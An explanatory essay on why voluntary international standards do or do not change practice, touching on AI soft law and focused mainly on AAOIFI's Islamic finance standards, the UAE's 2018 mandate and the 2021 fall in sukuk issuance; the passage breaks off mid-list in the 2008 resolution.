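# How voluntary international AI safety standards gain or fail to gain real uptake

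## Voluntary standards and the ways they are taken up

A voluntary standard is a written rule that its author has no power to enforce, and a company that departs from it breaks no law. Governments, industry associations and specialist bodies publish such rules on subjects from bank capital to factory waste. Most international rules on AI safety are also voluntary, and they take the form of technical standards, codes of conduct and public pledges by companies.

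Some of these rules still matter a great deal, but the number of signatures is a poor guide to which ones. A standard can be adopted in dozens of countries and change little. International bodies had circulated many codes on banking and payments before the financial crisis of 2008, yet the regulators who had them neither foresaw the crisis nor stopped it, according to legal scholar Chris Brummer's chapter in Cissé, Bradlow and Kingsbury's *International Financial Institutions and Global Legal Governance* (2012). Standards with few formal adopters can also shape a market. The Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), a body in Bahrain, listed only seven jurisdictions that had adopted its standards when El-Qalqili's *Takaful* (2017), a study of Islamic insurance, described those standards as widely accepted in the industry.

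Formal adoption is a declaration by a state, regulator or firm that it follows a standard, or a certificate to that effect. Uptake is a change in what the adopter does that it would not have made otherwise.

### Soft law and who writes it

Voluntary standards are a form of soft law, the lawyers' term for rules that set expectations but do not by themselves create legally enforceable duties. Other people can still attach consequences to them. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives two examples in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). A court may hold a company liable for harm that resulted from ignoring well-established industry principles, and an insurer may refuse to cover a company that ignores them. Legislatures can also incorporate a standard into a statute by reference.

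Many voluntary standards come from standard setters, bodies that can publish a text but cannot compel anyone to follow it. Finance has the most developed system. Political forums such as the G20 set broad goals, and specialist committees turn them into detailed rules. For example, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the rules on how much capital a bank should hold against losses. National regulators sit on many of these committees and then decide whether to adopt the rules in their own countries. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank later check on some of those countries.

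Soft law is attractive because it is fast. It needs no treaty or parliamentary majority, it can apply across borders, and its drafters can revise it when the technology changes. Marchant recalls discussions of nanotechnology some fifteen years earlier in which participants insisted that only hard law would be enough, but in 2021 the United States still had no statute specific to the field.

AI has soft law of nearly every type. Principles are the broadest. BIICL, a British institute for international and comparative law, cites the AI Principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, and the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI that UNESCO adopted in 2021. Technical standards are more detailed. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and firms can be certified against it. The US National Institute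 of Standards and Technology published a risk management framework in 2023. Codes of conduct, such as the one the G7 governments produced through their Hiroshima AI Process, address developers directly. There are also private certification schemes and individual companies' safety pledges. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards from four standard-setting organisations alone.

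In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez identified 634 AI soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019. Public authorities created more than a third. According to *Soft law 2.0*, an account of the same database, 344 of the programmes were recommendations or strategies, 158 were statements of principle, 60 were standards and 16 were certification or voluntary programmes. Only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That count was generous, since it included staff training and in-house "champions" as well as third-party checks. The figures predate ISO/IEC 42001 and the G7 code, so they describe only the field's early years.

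### Why anyone obeys a rule that binds nobody

*How International Financial Law Works (and How it Doesn't)* (Brummer, 2010) argues that international financial rules do not enforce themselves, because they have losers. A capital requirement that suits one country's banks may take business from another country's banks, and the second country then has a reason to promise compliance and quietly defect. Legal theorists had tended to see these rules as coordination devices, like the rule of driving on the right, which nobody gains by breaking once most drivers follow it. The paper instead attributes compliance to three pressures.

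Reputation works on regulators because they need one another for information, help with cross-border cases and support in the next negotiation. If a regulator breaks its word, the others become less willing to rely on it. Market discipline works mainly on firms. Investors and trading partners have more faith in a well-supervised company and will pay more for its shares or lend to it at lower rates, so firms from a country with a poor record may face higher costs of capital. Institutional pressure comes from organisations that control something the adopter wants, such as a loan or membership.

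The same kind of pressure exists outside finance. Marchant's best example is stem cell research, where the top journals require authors to show that they followed agreed research standards. Researchers who want to publish in those journals have to comply, even if no state requires it.

All three pressures depend on someone noticing whether a standard is followed. Brummer, in a chapter in Cissé and colleagues, argues that a standard has the most pull when markets regard it as important and when both regulators and markets can judge who complies. Before 2008 they often could not judge compliance. The IMF and the World Bank ran a programme to assess how well countries applied the main financial standards, but most countries, including the United States, had never gone through it. National authorities supplied much of their own data, and the results became public only with the assessed country's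 permission. Many regulators had resisted a compulsory version in 1999, according to Brummer because they did not want markets to see the findings. After the crisis the IMF made assessments mandatory every five years for 25 jurisdictions with systemically important financial sectors.

Bill Bratton, a scholar of business law who reviewed Brummer's book on the subject for Jotwell in 2012, accepted that reputation constrains regulators but doubted that anyone should count on it. He cited American managers of the 1980s, who gave up reputations for fair dealing with workers and creditors, built over decades, once the costs and benefits shifted. There is some statistical evidence on the other side. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments tended to comply with international monetary law when other countries in their region did. She gave more weight to market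 competition than to overt pressure from the IMF. The rules she studied were legally binding, however, so her result supports Brummer's mechanisms but doesn't show that they are enough for soft law.

El-Qalqili applied the framework to AAOIFI, with mixed results. Market discipline seemed plausible, since customers buy Islamic products because they are Islamic, and a recognised label becomes more valuable as more firms use it. The reputational benefit to regulators was harder to establish. Saudi Arabia, a major member, departs from AAOIFI's standard on Islamic insurance. The standard gives the surplus in an insurance fund to the policyholders, while Saudi rules direct at least 90% of it to the shareholders' side. Saudi Arabia was also the largest market for such insurance, so its regulator had less to fear from others' disapproval.

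Marchant expects a similar difficulty with AI. Companies will readily follow a guideline that makes their products work together or improves their reputation, but it is harder to get them to follow one that reduces their profits, such as a rule against deploying techniques that manipulate users.

### From publication to result

A standard that succeeds usually passes through five steps, and different evidence bears on each.

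| Step | What happens | Evidence for it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | A standard setter issues a text | The text | Whether anyone uses it |
| Endorsement | A regulator recommends the standard, rewards its use or requires it | Circulars, licence conditions, purchasing rules | Whether firms respond |
| Formal adoption | A state, regulator or firm declares that it follows the standard, or obtains a certificate | Statutes, lists of signatories, counts of certificates | Whether daily work has changed |
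| Practice | The adopter acts differently because of the standard | Inspections, audits with access to records, comparison with similar non-adopters | Whether the change does any good |
| Result | The harm in question becomes rarer or milder | Data on accidents, losses or pollution, again with a comparison | Which part of the standard was responsible |

Firms may adopt a standard years before any regulator endorses it, or without any endorsement. Under a mandate, a regulator makes the standard compulsory for the firms it licenses, so endorsement and formal adoption happen together. All licensed firms have then adopted the standard on paper, but the regulator may or may not inspect them.

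Evidence for the first three steps is plentiful because it is easy to collect. Anyone can count signatories, for example. Evidence about practice requires access to the adopter's work. It also requires a comparison, because organisations that sign a code are often already doing what it says. Suppose 100 firms sign a code that requires them to test products before release. If 85 of them tested before they signed and 90 do so a year later, the increase that might be credited to the code is five firms. If testing also rose by five in every hundred among similar firms that never signed, the code may have caused none of that increase, and the best estimate of uptake is zero.

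### Decoupling

Sociologists call the gap between these steps decoupling, a term used by John Meyer and Brian Rowan in 1977. Their paper *Institutionalized Organizations* argues that many organisations have the same formal offices, plans and procedures, whether or not these help with the work, because they bring legitimacy. Funders, regulators and the public reward organisations for having structures that look proper. Where those structures get in the way, managers keep them on paper and let staff carry on as before. The paper adds that such organisations tend to keep inspection superficial, since a close look would expose the gap.

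A regulator can officially adopt an international standard and then under-enforce or ignore it, as Brummer notes in *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Financial Law* (2015), or adopt only the convenient parts of an agreement.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell widened the idea in their 2012 paper *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, which distinguishes two gaps. The familiar one is between policy and practice, where a firm adopts a rule but does not follow it. The other is between means and ends, where the firm follows the rule faithfully but the rule does not achieve its purpose.

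Banks could comply fully with the first Basel accord on bank capital, agreed in 1988, and still make riskier loans. The accord required banks to hold capital in proportion to the riskiness of their assets, but it sorted assets into a few coarse classes and gave every commercial loan the same weight. A loan to a financially weak company therefore required no more capital than a loan to a sound one, and it paid a higher rate of interest, which gave banks a reason to lend to riskier borrowers.

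Verification, meaning a check by someone other than the adopter, is the natural remedy when firms ignore a rule they have signed. It helps much less when the rule itself aims at the wrong thing, and it can make matters worse, because auditors prefer requirements they can tick off and firms then focus on those requirements. Bromley and Powell describe growing demands for accountability and transparency, which push organisations to bring practice into line with policy. Where those demands succeed, the main remaining concern is the gap between means and ends.

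### What buyers can learn from a certificate

Market discipline is difficult because buyers often cannot see which suppliers are careful, and all suppliers will claim to be. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973, using education and the job market as his example, that a claim becomes believable when it is harder to make falsely than truthfully. Adopting a standard to show buyers or investors a quality they cannot see directly is a form of market signalling. A paper by Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues in Technology and Society's *Special Issue on Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies the idea to AI, presenting certification as a way to reduce such differences in information.

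A certificate separates careful firms from careless ones when

cost to a careful firm < reward < cost to a careless firm.

The reward for certification is whatever it brings in, such as a higher price or a contract. Certification costs a careful firm less because it already keeps the records and runs the tests that the auditor wants to see, while a careless firm would have to start from nothing.

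Suppose certification brings a reward of 100 and costs a careful firm 40 and a careless firm 150. The careful firm gains 60 by getting certified, while the careless firm would lose 50 and so stays away. Only careful firms get certified, so a buyer who knows nothing else about a firm can rely on the certificate.

Now suppose an auditor who accepts thin paperwork enters the market, and the careless firm can pass at a cost of 60. It gains 40 by applying, so it applies. The careful firm still gains 60, so it applies too. With both kinds of firm certified, the certificate no longer distinguishes them and is worthless to the buyer, even though its text is unchanged and more certificates have been issued.

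Buyers may eventually notice and pay less. Suppose half of all firms are careful and a buyer would pay 100 extra for a firm known to be careful. A certificate that every firm holds is then worth only 50. Certification costs careless firms 60, so they drop out until careful firms make up 60% of holders and the certificate is worth 60. The certificate still gives buyers some information, but a careful firm's net gain falls from 60 to 20 because of lax audits it never used. If the careless firms' cost falls below 50, every firm keeps buying the certificate, even though it doesn't distinguish careful firms from careless ones, because not having it would look bad.

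Everything in this example depends on the auditor, whom the audited firm commonly chooses and pays. That arrangement can lead to weak scrutiny, as it has in finance. Brummer describes the credit rating agencies before 2008 as burdened by conflicts of interest and says that they gave little scrutiny to the property loans behind the securities they rated.

A certificate can be a reliable signal even when there is no uptake. In the first version of the example, the careful firm was already careful before it applied, and the careless firm stayed careless. The certificate usefully helped buyers choose, but neither firm changed how it worked. If the reward rises above 150 and the audit stays strict, it becomes worthwhile for the careless firm to improve, provided that the 150 pays for better practice and not just better files.

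### Islamic finance in brief

AAOIFI and a second standard setter, the Islamic Financial Services Board in Kuala Lumpur, write voluntary standards for Islamic finance, an industry whose customers want to save, borrow and insure without breaking religious law. The central rule is a ban on *riba*, which most scholars take to cover interest on loans. Gambling and excessive uncertainty in contracts are also prohibited. A bank that cannot charge interest has to profit in other ways, such as reselling goods at a mark-up, leasing out property or taking a share in a business. Sukuk, the industry's alternative to bonds, are investment certificates that give holders a share in assets, so an investor might receive rent from a building instead of interest. Islamic banks appoint panels of religious scholars, known as Sharia boards, to rule on their products, including whether a contract avoids interest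 or merely renames it. The industry's two early centres, Malaysia and the Gulf, follow different schools of Islamic law, and one board may reject a product that another approves. Few customers can judge the products themselves, just as a buyer may be unable to tell a careful firm from a careless one. AAOIFI has its own Sharia board of up to 21 scholars, part of whose task is to bring the other boards' rulings closer together.

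## AAOIFI: Islamic finance standards and the central banks that require them

Islamic banks founded AAOIFI to protect themselves from their regulators. *Islamic Banking and the Politics of International Financial Harmonization* (Smith, 2005) traces the idea to 1987, when Islamic banks discussed separate accounting standards at a meeting under the Islamic Development Bank, a public lender to Muslim countries. They endorsed the plan in 1989, and the organisation registered in Bahrain in 1991, though some accounts date its founding to 1990. The Islamic Development Bank funded it with the industry's four largest institutions: the Faisal and Al-Baraka groups, Al-Rajhi and Kuwait Finance House.

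Smith interviewed bankers and central bank officials in the Gulf. The regulators had mostly studied at Western institutions and wanted to enforce international norms, and many regarded Islamic finance as an embarrassment. One official in the United Arab Emirates asked her why the word "Islamic" in a bank's name should earn it different treatment. The Islamic banks expected their central banks to impose rules designed for conventional banks, and they wanted an alternative ready. The big groups had the most to gain from a common standard because they worked in several countries with different rules. Some small local banks were happy with the existing confusion.

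Capital rules show how much money was at stake. The Basel Committee requires a bank's capital to equal at least 8% of its assets, weighted for risk. Islamic banks raise much of their money through profit-sharing accounts, whose holders are supposed to bear losses as well as share gains. AAOIFI argued that these accounts absorb losses much as shareholders' capital does, so a bank should be able to subtract them from its risk-weighted assets. In 2001 Bahrain's regulator let banks subtract half. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100, profit-sharing accounts of 60 and capital of 6. Its capital ratio is 6%, which is too low. Subtracting half the accounts, or 30, raises the ratio to 6/70, or about 8.6%, and the bank passes without raising new capital. A weakness in AAOIFI's argument, which Smith also notes, is that competition pushed Islamic banks to pay account holders nearly the going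 deposit rate, and the banks almost never passed on a loss.

Islamic banks created AAOIFI because they distrusted their central banks, but only those central banks could make reluctant banks follow its standards. AAOIFI's officials therefore lobbied authorities above the regulators, and recognition by the IMF helped make separate Islamic rules respectable.

Smith's account suggests two further reasons why regulators in the Gulf and Malaysia changed their minds. They disliked banks writing their own capital rules, which helped bring about the Islamic Financial Services Board in 2002 and gave state authorities a larger say. They also saw a commercial opportunity. Bahrain and Malaysia had invested heavily in offshore financial centres, and each hoped to become the industry's hub. In 2001 they joined Indonesia, Sudan and the Islamic Development Bank in agreeing to set up a body to promote Islamic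 securities, with headquarters in Bahrain and a Malaysian banker as chief executive. Smith relies largely on interviews with participants, which are good evidence that these motives existed but cannot show how much each one mattered.

By its own count, AAOIFI had more than 200 standards in February 2026, covering accounting, auditing, governance, ethics and Sharia. The Sharia standards, numbered 1 to 61, set conditions for particular contracts, such as what a bank must own before it can resell goods at a mark-up. They do not cover large parts of contract law, including how a contract is formed and what a court should award for a breach. Drafting is slow. When Smith described the process, a committee's proposals went to AAOIFI's Sharia scholars, then to about 300 institutions for comment and to a public hearing, and then back to the scholars.

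### Counting the adopters

The number of countries that have adopted AAOIFI's standards depends mostly on what counts as adoption. Smith counted three that had adopted them in full: Bahrain, Sudan and Qatar. AAOIFI's later figures use wider definitions, and so does the figure Islamic Finance News published from AAOIFI's 2022 survey.

| Date | Count | What the count includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
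| 2005 | 3 states | Full adoption | Smith |
| 2018 | More than 19 countries and jurisdictions | Full or partial adoption, including adoption still under way; more than seven others used the standards as guidance | AAOIFI |
| 2020 | 27 countries, 40 regulatory jurisdictions | Also reference material, supplementary reporting and local rules based on the standards | AAOIFI |
| June 2022 | 36 countries, 43 jurisdictions | Much the same as in 2020; jurisdictions where adoption is voluntary are additional | AAOIFI |
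| 2022 survey | More than 45 countries, more than 50 jurisdictions | Adoption "at various levels" | Islamic Finance News |

The figures rise quickly, but the definition widened between 2005 and 2020, so the table cannot show how much of the rise in those years came from new adopters. AAOIFI's own web page on adoption gives a shorter list of 21 countries and bodies that follow the Sharia standards "fully, partially or as guidance". Seventeen are countries, and the others are three financial centres with their own regulators, in Astana, Dubai and Qatar, and the Islamic Development Bank Group, which helped to found AAOIFI. According to a footnote, a survey of the exact number is still under way and some of the information may be out of date.

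Whether a country counts as an adopter also depends on the type of AAOIFI standard. The UAE, for example, is on the list for Sharia standards but not on the lists for accounting or governance.

None of these counts measures uptake. In early 2026, some 35 years after AAOIFI was founded, its accounting board noted that work had begun on reports to assess how far countries apply the standards and whether financial reporting improves as a result.

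### From mandate to voluntary use

Bahrain is the clearest example of a country that mandates AAOIFI's standards. In *The Standardization of Islamic Financial Law*, Ercanbrack (2020) calls it the most notable of the few states that have adopted the Sharia standards in full. Bahrain has also written AAOIFI's rules on Sharia boards into its banking regulation. Most other countries, according to Ercanbrack, adopt the standards only in part or use them only as guidance.

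Pakistan's central bank adopts AAOIFI's standards a few at a time and amends them. In 2022 it adopted four more, including standards on advance-payment sales and irrigation partnerships, bringing its total to 20. The head of its Islamic banking department said in AAOIFI's announcement that the four came "with certain clarifications/amendments" and that the remaining standards were in process. The country's securities regulator had separately adopted seven. AAOIFI's web page lists Pakistan among the places where the standards are mandatory, though this is true of about a third of them, in Pakistan's version. A count of adopters also doesn't show whether a country's amendments loosened or tightened the standards.

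Other regulators use the standards as guidance. Kuwait recommends them, and Kazakhstan drew on them for its national rules.

Saudi Arabia does not require AAOIFI's standards, so they are a voluntary benchmark for Saudi banks and companies. Saudi owners controlled the Faisal and Al-Baraka groups, two of AAOIFI's four private founders, but when Smith was writing, the Saudi state did not recognise Islamic finance as a separate category. Indonesia and Malaysia do not make the standards compulsory either. Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, reports that these three countries account for more than 70% of the sukuk issued each year, so most of the sukuk market lies outside any AAOIFI mandate.

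Malaysia has compulsory rules of its own. The central bank's Shariah Advisory Council decides which contracts are acceptable, and anyone who breaks its rulings risks up to eight years in prison or a fine of up to 25 million ringgit, which Ercanbrack puts at about $6.3 million. Some of its rulings contradict AAOIFI's. For example, Malaysia permits *bay' al-'inah*, which AAOIFI forbids. In this arrangement, a bank might sell a customer an asset for 110, payable in a year, and immediately buy it back for 100 in cash. The customer then has 100 in cash and owes 110, as with a loan at 10% interest. Ercanbrack nevertheless judges Malaysia the most standardised Islamic finance market in the world. Malaysian banks behave consistently because the state enforces its own rules.

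### The UAE makes the standards compulsory

Researchers can compare practice in the UAE before and after a mandate because the dates are known and the market is large. AAOIFI's chairman put the country's share of global Islamic banking at about 20% in 2018.

A lawsuit by Dana Gas, a UAE energy company, had just embarrassed the industry. The company had issued $700 million of sukuk as a *mudaraba*, a partnership in which investors supply the capital and a manager runs the business. Under the classical rules, which the UAE's civil code repeats, the investors bear any loss, but the Dana Gas contract guaranteed them full repayment, as a bond would. In 2017 the company asked the UAE courts to declare its own sukuk unlawful, which would have freed it from the original terms. It settled with investors in May 2018, before the courts had resolved the question.

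The mandate came two months later. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Higher Shari'ah Authority Resolution No. 18/3/2018* (2018) made AAOIFI's Sharia standards binding from 1 September 2018 on every institution that does Islamic business under the central bank's licence, including the Islamic sections of conventional banks. The standards are a minimum. The resolution also covers any standards that AAOIFI, a private body in Bahrain, later amends or issues, so AAOIFI can continue to set rules for the UAE's banks.

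Each institution had until the end of 2018 to submit a plan for revising its existing products and until 31 December 2020 to finish the work. Its own Sharia board must confirm compliance in an annual report to the Higher Shari'ah Authority, the central bank's religious panel. If the board wants to depart from a standard, the bank has to ask the Authority first and give religious grounds.

The mandate had gaps. Ercanbrack notes that it did not cover sukuk from companies outside the Islamic finance business. Two financial free zones, in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, have their own regulators and lie outside the federal banking law, according to Afridi & Angell's *Islamic Finance and Markets United Arab Emirates* (2022).

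A second resolution in December 2019 dealt with much of the first gap by regulating the buyers and middlemen. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Higher Shari’ah Authority Resolution No. 108/8/2019* (2019) applied the minimum to any sukuk that an Islamic institution issued, bought, arranged or marketed. An Islamic institution that was offered a sukuk that broke the standards had to inform the central bank immediately. Conventional banks also had to ensure that any sukuk they arranged or marketed complied. A property company could still issue a non-compliant sukuk, but Islamic banks in the UAE could not buy it and no licensed bank could help to sell it.

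### The fall in 2021

The trouble with issuance began more than two years after the mandate took effect, and Reuters' *UAE sukuk standards slow issuance, distort prices, investors say* (2021) gives one reason for the delay. Many issuers sell sukuk repeatedly under a standing set of documents, known as a programme, and programmes created before the mandate were exempt. The deadline for revising old products also expired at the end of 2020. Arab News' *Sukuk growth may be blunted by UAE standards controversy* (2021) reported that the UAE also adopted AAOIFI's Standard 59, on the sale of debt, at the start of 2021.

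The main dispute was over tangibility, meaning how much of a sukuk's backing must be physical assets, such as buildings, rather than debts owed by others. Most Gulf scholars do not allow investors to trade debts at a discount, so they find it hard to accept a sukuk certificate backed mainly by debts. The UAE's rules required enough tangible assets for the whole life of the sukuk. Local banks could not buy some issues. Scholars at different UAE institutions also disagreed about whether a sukuk from Saudi Arabia's National Commercial Bank complied, which unsettled buyers further.

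The credit rating agency Fitch reported that UAE sukuk volumes fell by 54.1% in 2021, while issuance of conventional bonds, which AAOIFI's standards did not affect, rose by 239.3%. Fitch attributed much of this to the complications of complying with the standards.

Other causes may have contributed. Higher oil prices reduced some governments' need to borrow, which Fitch cited as a drag on sukuk in a report covered by The Edge Markets, a Malaysian news site. In the same report, Fitch attributed a 27% third-quarter drop across the Gulf and four other countries mainly to the usual seasonal pattern and to AAOIFI. A few large deals can also swing a single country's annual total, and percentages alone do not show whether 2020 was a normal year.

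Global sukuk issuance rose by 42.3% in 2021 on Fitch's later figures, or by 36.1% on its earlier ones, while UAE issuance fell, so a general slump is the least convincing explanation. The jump in bonds is also evidence against the idea that UAE borrowers simply needed less money, although the companies that sold bonds may not have been the ones that would otherwise have sold sukuk. A comparison with similar issuers in a Gulf country without a mandate would be a better test. The mandate probably caused a substantial part of the fall, but the available evidence doesn't show how much.

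That fall is some evidence of uptake. If banks had formally adopted the standards but kept buying as before, issuers would have had no reason to switch to bonds.

The market then adjusted. Sukuk issuance by UAE-based entities rose by 88.4% in the first half of 2022 compared with the previous six months, while bond issuance rose by 9.2%. Funds Global MENA's *UAE adopts sukuk standard* (2022) described volumes as back to normal, but Fitch's percentages are not enough to confirm this. Sukuk issuance in 2021 was about 46% of the 2020 total. If it was spread evenly over the year, issuance in the first half of 2022 was about 43% of the 2020 total, still below the 50% that would match the 2020 average. If about 58% of it came in the second half, the recovery was complete by mid-2022. It is plausible that much of the issuance came later in 2021, since a sukuk lawyer in Dubai, quoted in Akin Gump's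 *Rizwan Kanji Quoted on Sukuk Markets, ESG*, placed the difficulties with Standard 59 mainly at the beginning of that year.

The mandate disrupted the sukuk market but did not drive it from the UAE permanently. In 2025 the Gulf states produced 45% of the world's sukuk, with Saudi Arabia and the UAE the main contributors, according to Euromoney's *Islamic Finance Trends in MEA Report* (2026).

### Why issuers abroad changed their contracts

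Companies and governments outside the UAE had no duty to follow the central bank's resolutions, but many wanted to sell sukuk to investors who did. Foreign issuers already had 33 of Dubai's 72 sukuk listings before the mandate, Zawya reported in June 2018.

Fitch found that most of the sukuk it rated between 2021 and September 2022 contained new clauses, and that governments, banks and other companies had all adopted them. A typical clause defines a "tangibility event", which occurs when the share of physical assets falls too low. Investors can then sell their certificates back to the issuer before maturity. Fitch explained that failing to comply could reduce demand, because a sizeable share of the world's sukuk investors and arrangers were in the UAE and answered to its central bank.

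A regulator was behind this market discipline. AAOIFI had published Sharia standards for years, and investors had been free to insist on them, but issuers rewrote their contracts on this scale only after one central bank restricted what a large group of buyers could hold. Sellers in countries with no mandate then had to meet the standard or lose those buyers.

Compliance is easier for companies with plenty of property, which can readily keep their ratio above the limit. A firm with few physical assets may have to borrow less, and if its ratio drops, it may suddenly have to repay investors early. Fitch therefore saw a possible benefit in the built-in cap on debt, but also a new risk that an issuer could run short of cash. It updated its rating criteria for sukuk in June 2022 to account for the changes.

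The new clauses change what issuers promise, but don't yet show whether issuers will keep those promises. When Fitch wrote, no tangibility event had occurred and no investor had used the right to sell back. Issuers had adapted to varying degrees.

### Markets, courts and scholars

Ercanbrack argues that market forces and national legal systems drive most of the standardisation of Islamic finance, rather than religious scholars reconciling several schools of law. Banks want contracts that are cheap to draft and that investors recognise, and courts need rules they can enforce. Scholars then adapt classical law to practices that the market has already largely settled.

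He draws part of his evidence from deal documents. English law firms draft many of the industry's large international deals, starting from conventional documents. The Loan Market Association, a London trade body, publishes a guide for adapting its standard loan documents to Islamic finance, and the resulting agreements differ only slightly from the originals. Sukuk documents also closely follow those for international bonds.

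Courts give the parties to a contract another reason to use a published standard. In *Shamil Bank v. Beximco*, decided in England in 2004, the contract was subject to both English law and the principles of Sharia. The judges applied only English law and declined to decide the case on religious grounds, but they would have enforced specific Islamic rules if the parties had written them into the contract. Lawyers can take the wording of such rules from a published standard.

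In Malaysia, litigation led directly to a mandate. Courts could originally consult the central bank's Shariah Advisory Council but did not have to follow its advice. In 2008 a High Court judge examined the substance of a widely used form of Islamic home finance and ruled against it, which cast doubt on a large part of the industry. An appeal court reversed the decision, and a 2009 law required judges either to take the council's published rulings into account or to refer the question to the council. The council's ruling on a referral binds the court.

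The UAE's mandate does not go this far. The central bank can require banks to follow AAOIFI, but the legislature had not written the standards into law when Ercanbrack published his article, so judges had no duty to apply them. UAE courts regularly enforced interest payments, which commercial law allowed up to 12%. He therefore called the mandate a partial and "as yet ineffective" step towards standardisation. He also doubted that the sukuk market would accept AAOIFI's rules, since investors wanted something that paid like a bond.

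Later events support his view that markets matter, but give less support to his view that the mandate was weak. Issuers changed their contracts because UAE banks would not otherwise buy their sukuk, even though judges had no new duty. Scholars also had more influence in the 2021 dispute than his account suggests. Their disagreement over one Saudi bank's sukuk made investors hesitate, and their view of debt trading determined which assets an issuer needed.

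Ercanbrack's explanation for AAOIFI's patchy adoption elsewhere is more persuasive. Gulf scholars' stricter views predominate in its standards, which forbid some profitable contracts that Malaysia allows. Firms could spread the standards by adopting them voluntarily, but he found little sign that they had. When a standard restricts what firms can sell, most seem to adopt it only when a regulator or buyer insists.

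## Sukuk: AAOIFI's rules against market practice

Most sukuk pay a return tied to interest rates and give investors their money back on a fixed date, much as a bond does. AAOIFI's scholars have tried twice to make investors take more of the risk of owning assets. In 2008 they ruled against a common form of guarantee, and many issuers switched to a contract AAOIFI allowed, which paid investors in nearly the same way. In 2023 AAOIFI proposed a stricter rule, Standard 62, which was still a draft in June 2026.

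### How a sukuk can pay like a bond

Suppose a company owns an office building and wants to raise 100 for five years. It sets up a special-purpose company, a legal shell with no other business, which sells certificates to investors for 100 and uses the money to buy the building. The original company rents the building back for 5 a year, a figure chosen to match the interest on a loan. It also signs a purchase undertaking, a promise to buy the building back for 100 at the end of year five, or sooner if it misses a payment. The shell passes the rent and the final 100 to the investors, who get the same amount whatever the building is then worth.

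Qatar's government raised $700 million in a similar way in 2003. The shell bought land in Doha set aside for a medical complex, the government paid rent on it, and the land was to return to the government when the certificates matured. Maurer (2010), in *Form versus substance*, quotes the economist Mahmoud El-Gamal, who called the sale and lease "merely fiction". His test of ownership is who bears the loss if the property is destroyed, and he considered these certificates essentially identical to the government's other unsecured debt.

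A partnership can produce the same payments. Jebel Ali Free Zone, a Dubai company, raised 7.5 billion dirhams in 2007 through a *musharaka*, a partnership in which both sides contribute capital. *Purchase Undertakings in Recent Sukuk Issuances* (Coats and Motani, 2010) describes deals of this kind, in which the shell puts in the investors' cash, the company puts in assets, and each receives units in the partnership. The company then promises to buy the shell's units at their original value. Investors have a claim on the units and the promise, but not directly on the assets. The promise is slightly weaker than a bond guarantee, because if the company refuses to buy, an English court may decline to force it, and investors can then claim only the difference between the promised price and the market price. Rating agencies nevertheless gave such sukuk the same rating as the company's ordinary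 debt.

The industry calls these sukuk asset-based. In an asset-backed sukuk, the company sells the assets outright and investors depend on those assets for repayment. Tamweel, a home-finance company in the UAE, did this in 2007 with a $210 million portfolio of properties and leases. Tamweel had to take a property back only if it had given false information about the property at the time of sale, or if the customer objected to the transfer. If customers later stopped paying, the investors bore the loss.

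For the office building, the table shows what investors receive under each arrangement at the end of year five, on top of the rent.

| Situation at the end of year five | Asset-based, with buyback at face value | Asset-backed, with outright sale |
|---|---|---|
| Building worth 130, company solvent | 100 | 130 |
| Building worth 70, company solvent | 100 | 70 |
| Building worth 70, company insolvent, its creditors recover 30% | 30 | 70, if the courts uphold the sale |

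Real deals can be harder to classify. Saudi Electricity Company raised 5 billion riyals in 2007 by giving investors the right to certain meter-reading charges for 20 years. Investors bore the loss if customers did not pay, unless the company had been negligent. But after five years they could sell their certificates back for 90% of face value, and the deal was designed to pay them an extra 10% on the same date, for a total of 100%. Investors who waited until year ten could expect 60% from the sale and two extra payments of 10%, for a total of 80%. They therefore had a strong reason to sell after five years and recover their original capital, as they would with a five-year bond.

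### Usmani's judgement and the 2008 resolution

Muhammad Taqi Usmani, who chaired AAOIFI's board of scholars, told Reuters in November 2007 that about 85% of sukuk broke Islamic law because of their buyback promises. The remark "roiled" the market, according to *Sukuk should be treated as equity*, a Reuters report carried by Emirates 24|7 in June 2008.

Usmani explained his objections to three devices in a paper, *Sukuk and their Contemporary Applications*, which IslamiCity republished. The first lets the manager of the business keep any profit above a rate based on market interest, supposedly as a reward for good management. If a business should earn 15% and the market rate is 5%, a manager whose poor work cuts the profit to 10% still collects half of that profit as a reward. The second has the manager lend investors the shortfall in bad years and recover it later. The third is the buyback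 at face value, which protects investors' capital. Usmani considered the loan and the buyback unlawful, and the reward objectionable but not clearly forbidden.

AAOIFI's existing partnership standard, which Usmani quoted, already banned such buybacks by prohibiting a partner from promising to buy the other's share at face value. Sharia boards had approved the deals anyway. *AAOIFI Proposals Spark Fresh Sukuk Debate* (Parker, 2008) pointed out that the boards' members included some of AAOIFI's own scholars. According to Usmani, the boards had been lenient while Islamic banks were few and weak, and had expected the banks to move away from bond-like products over time. Instead, the banks had begun competing to offer more of them.

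Market incentives also discouraged compliance with the standard. Issuers argued that they could not get an investment-grade rating without guarantees. A KPMG director quoted in MEED's *The evolution of Islamic bonds* (2008) said that international investors were buying up to 70% of some sukuk, and that Western buyers had understood sukuk to be essentially fixed-income products. Usmani replied that rating agencies did not distinguish between what Islam permits and what it forbids, and that Islamic banks should trade sukuk among themselves and support an Islamic rating agency.

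The 85% figure is doubtful and is best read as an expert's rough impression. It does not appear in Usmani's paper, and Asharq Al-Awsat called the statement "obscure and unspecific". The rating agency Standard & Poor's put partnership-based sukuk at about 60% of the 2007 market. Usmani accepted that a sukuk based on a lease could include a buyback guarantee, so reaching 85% would mean including many sukuk that had other faults or used other contracts.

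AAOIFI's scholars followed with a formal resolution in February 2008. It advised Islamic institutions and their Sharia boards that:

- holders of tradable sukuk must own real assets, which the manager must remove from its own books;
- tradable sukuk must not represent debts, with narrow exceptions;
- a manager may not promise to lend investors money when earnings fall short, but may build up a reserve for this purpose;
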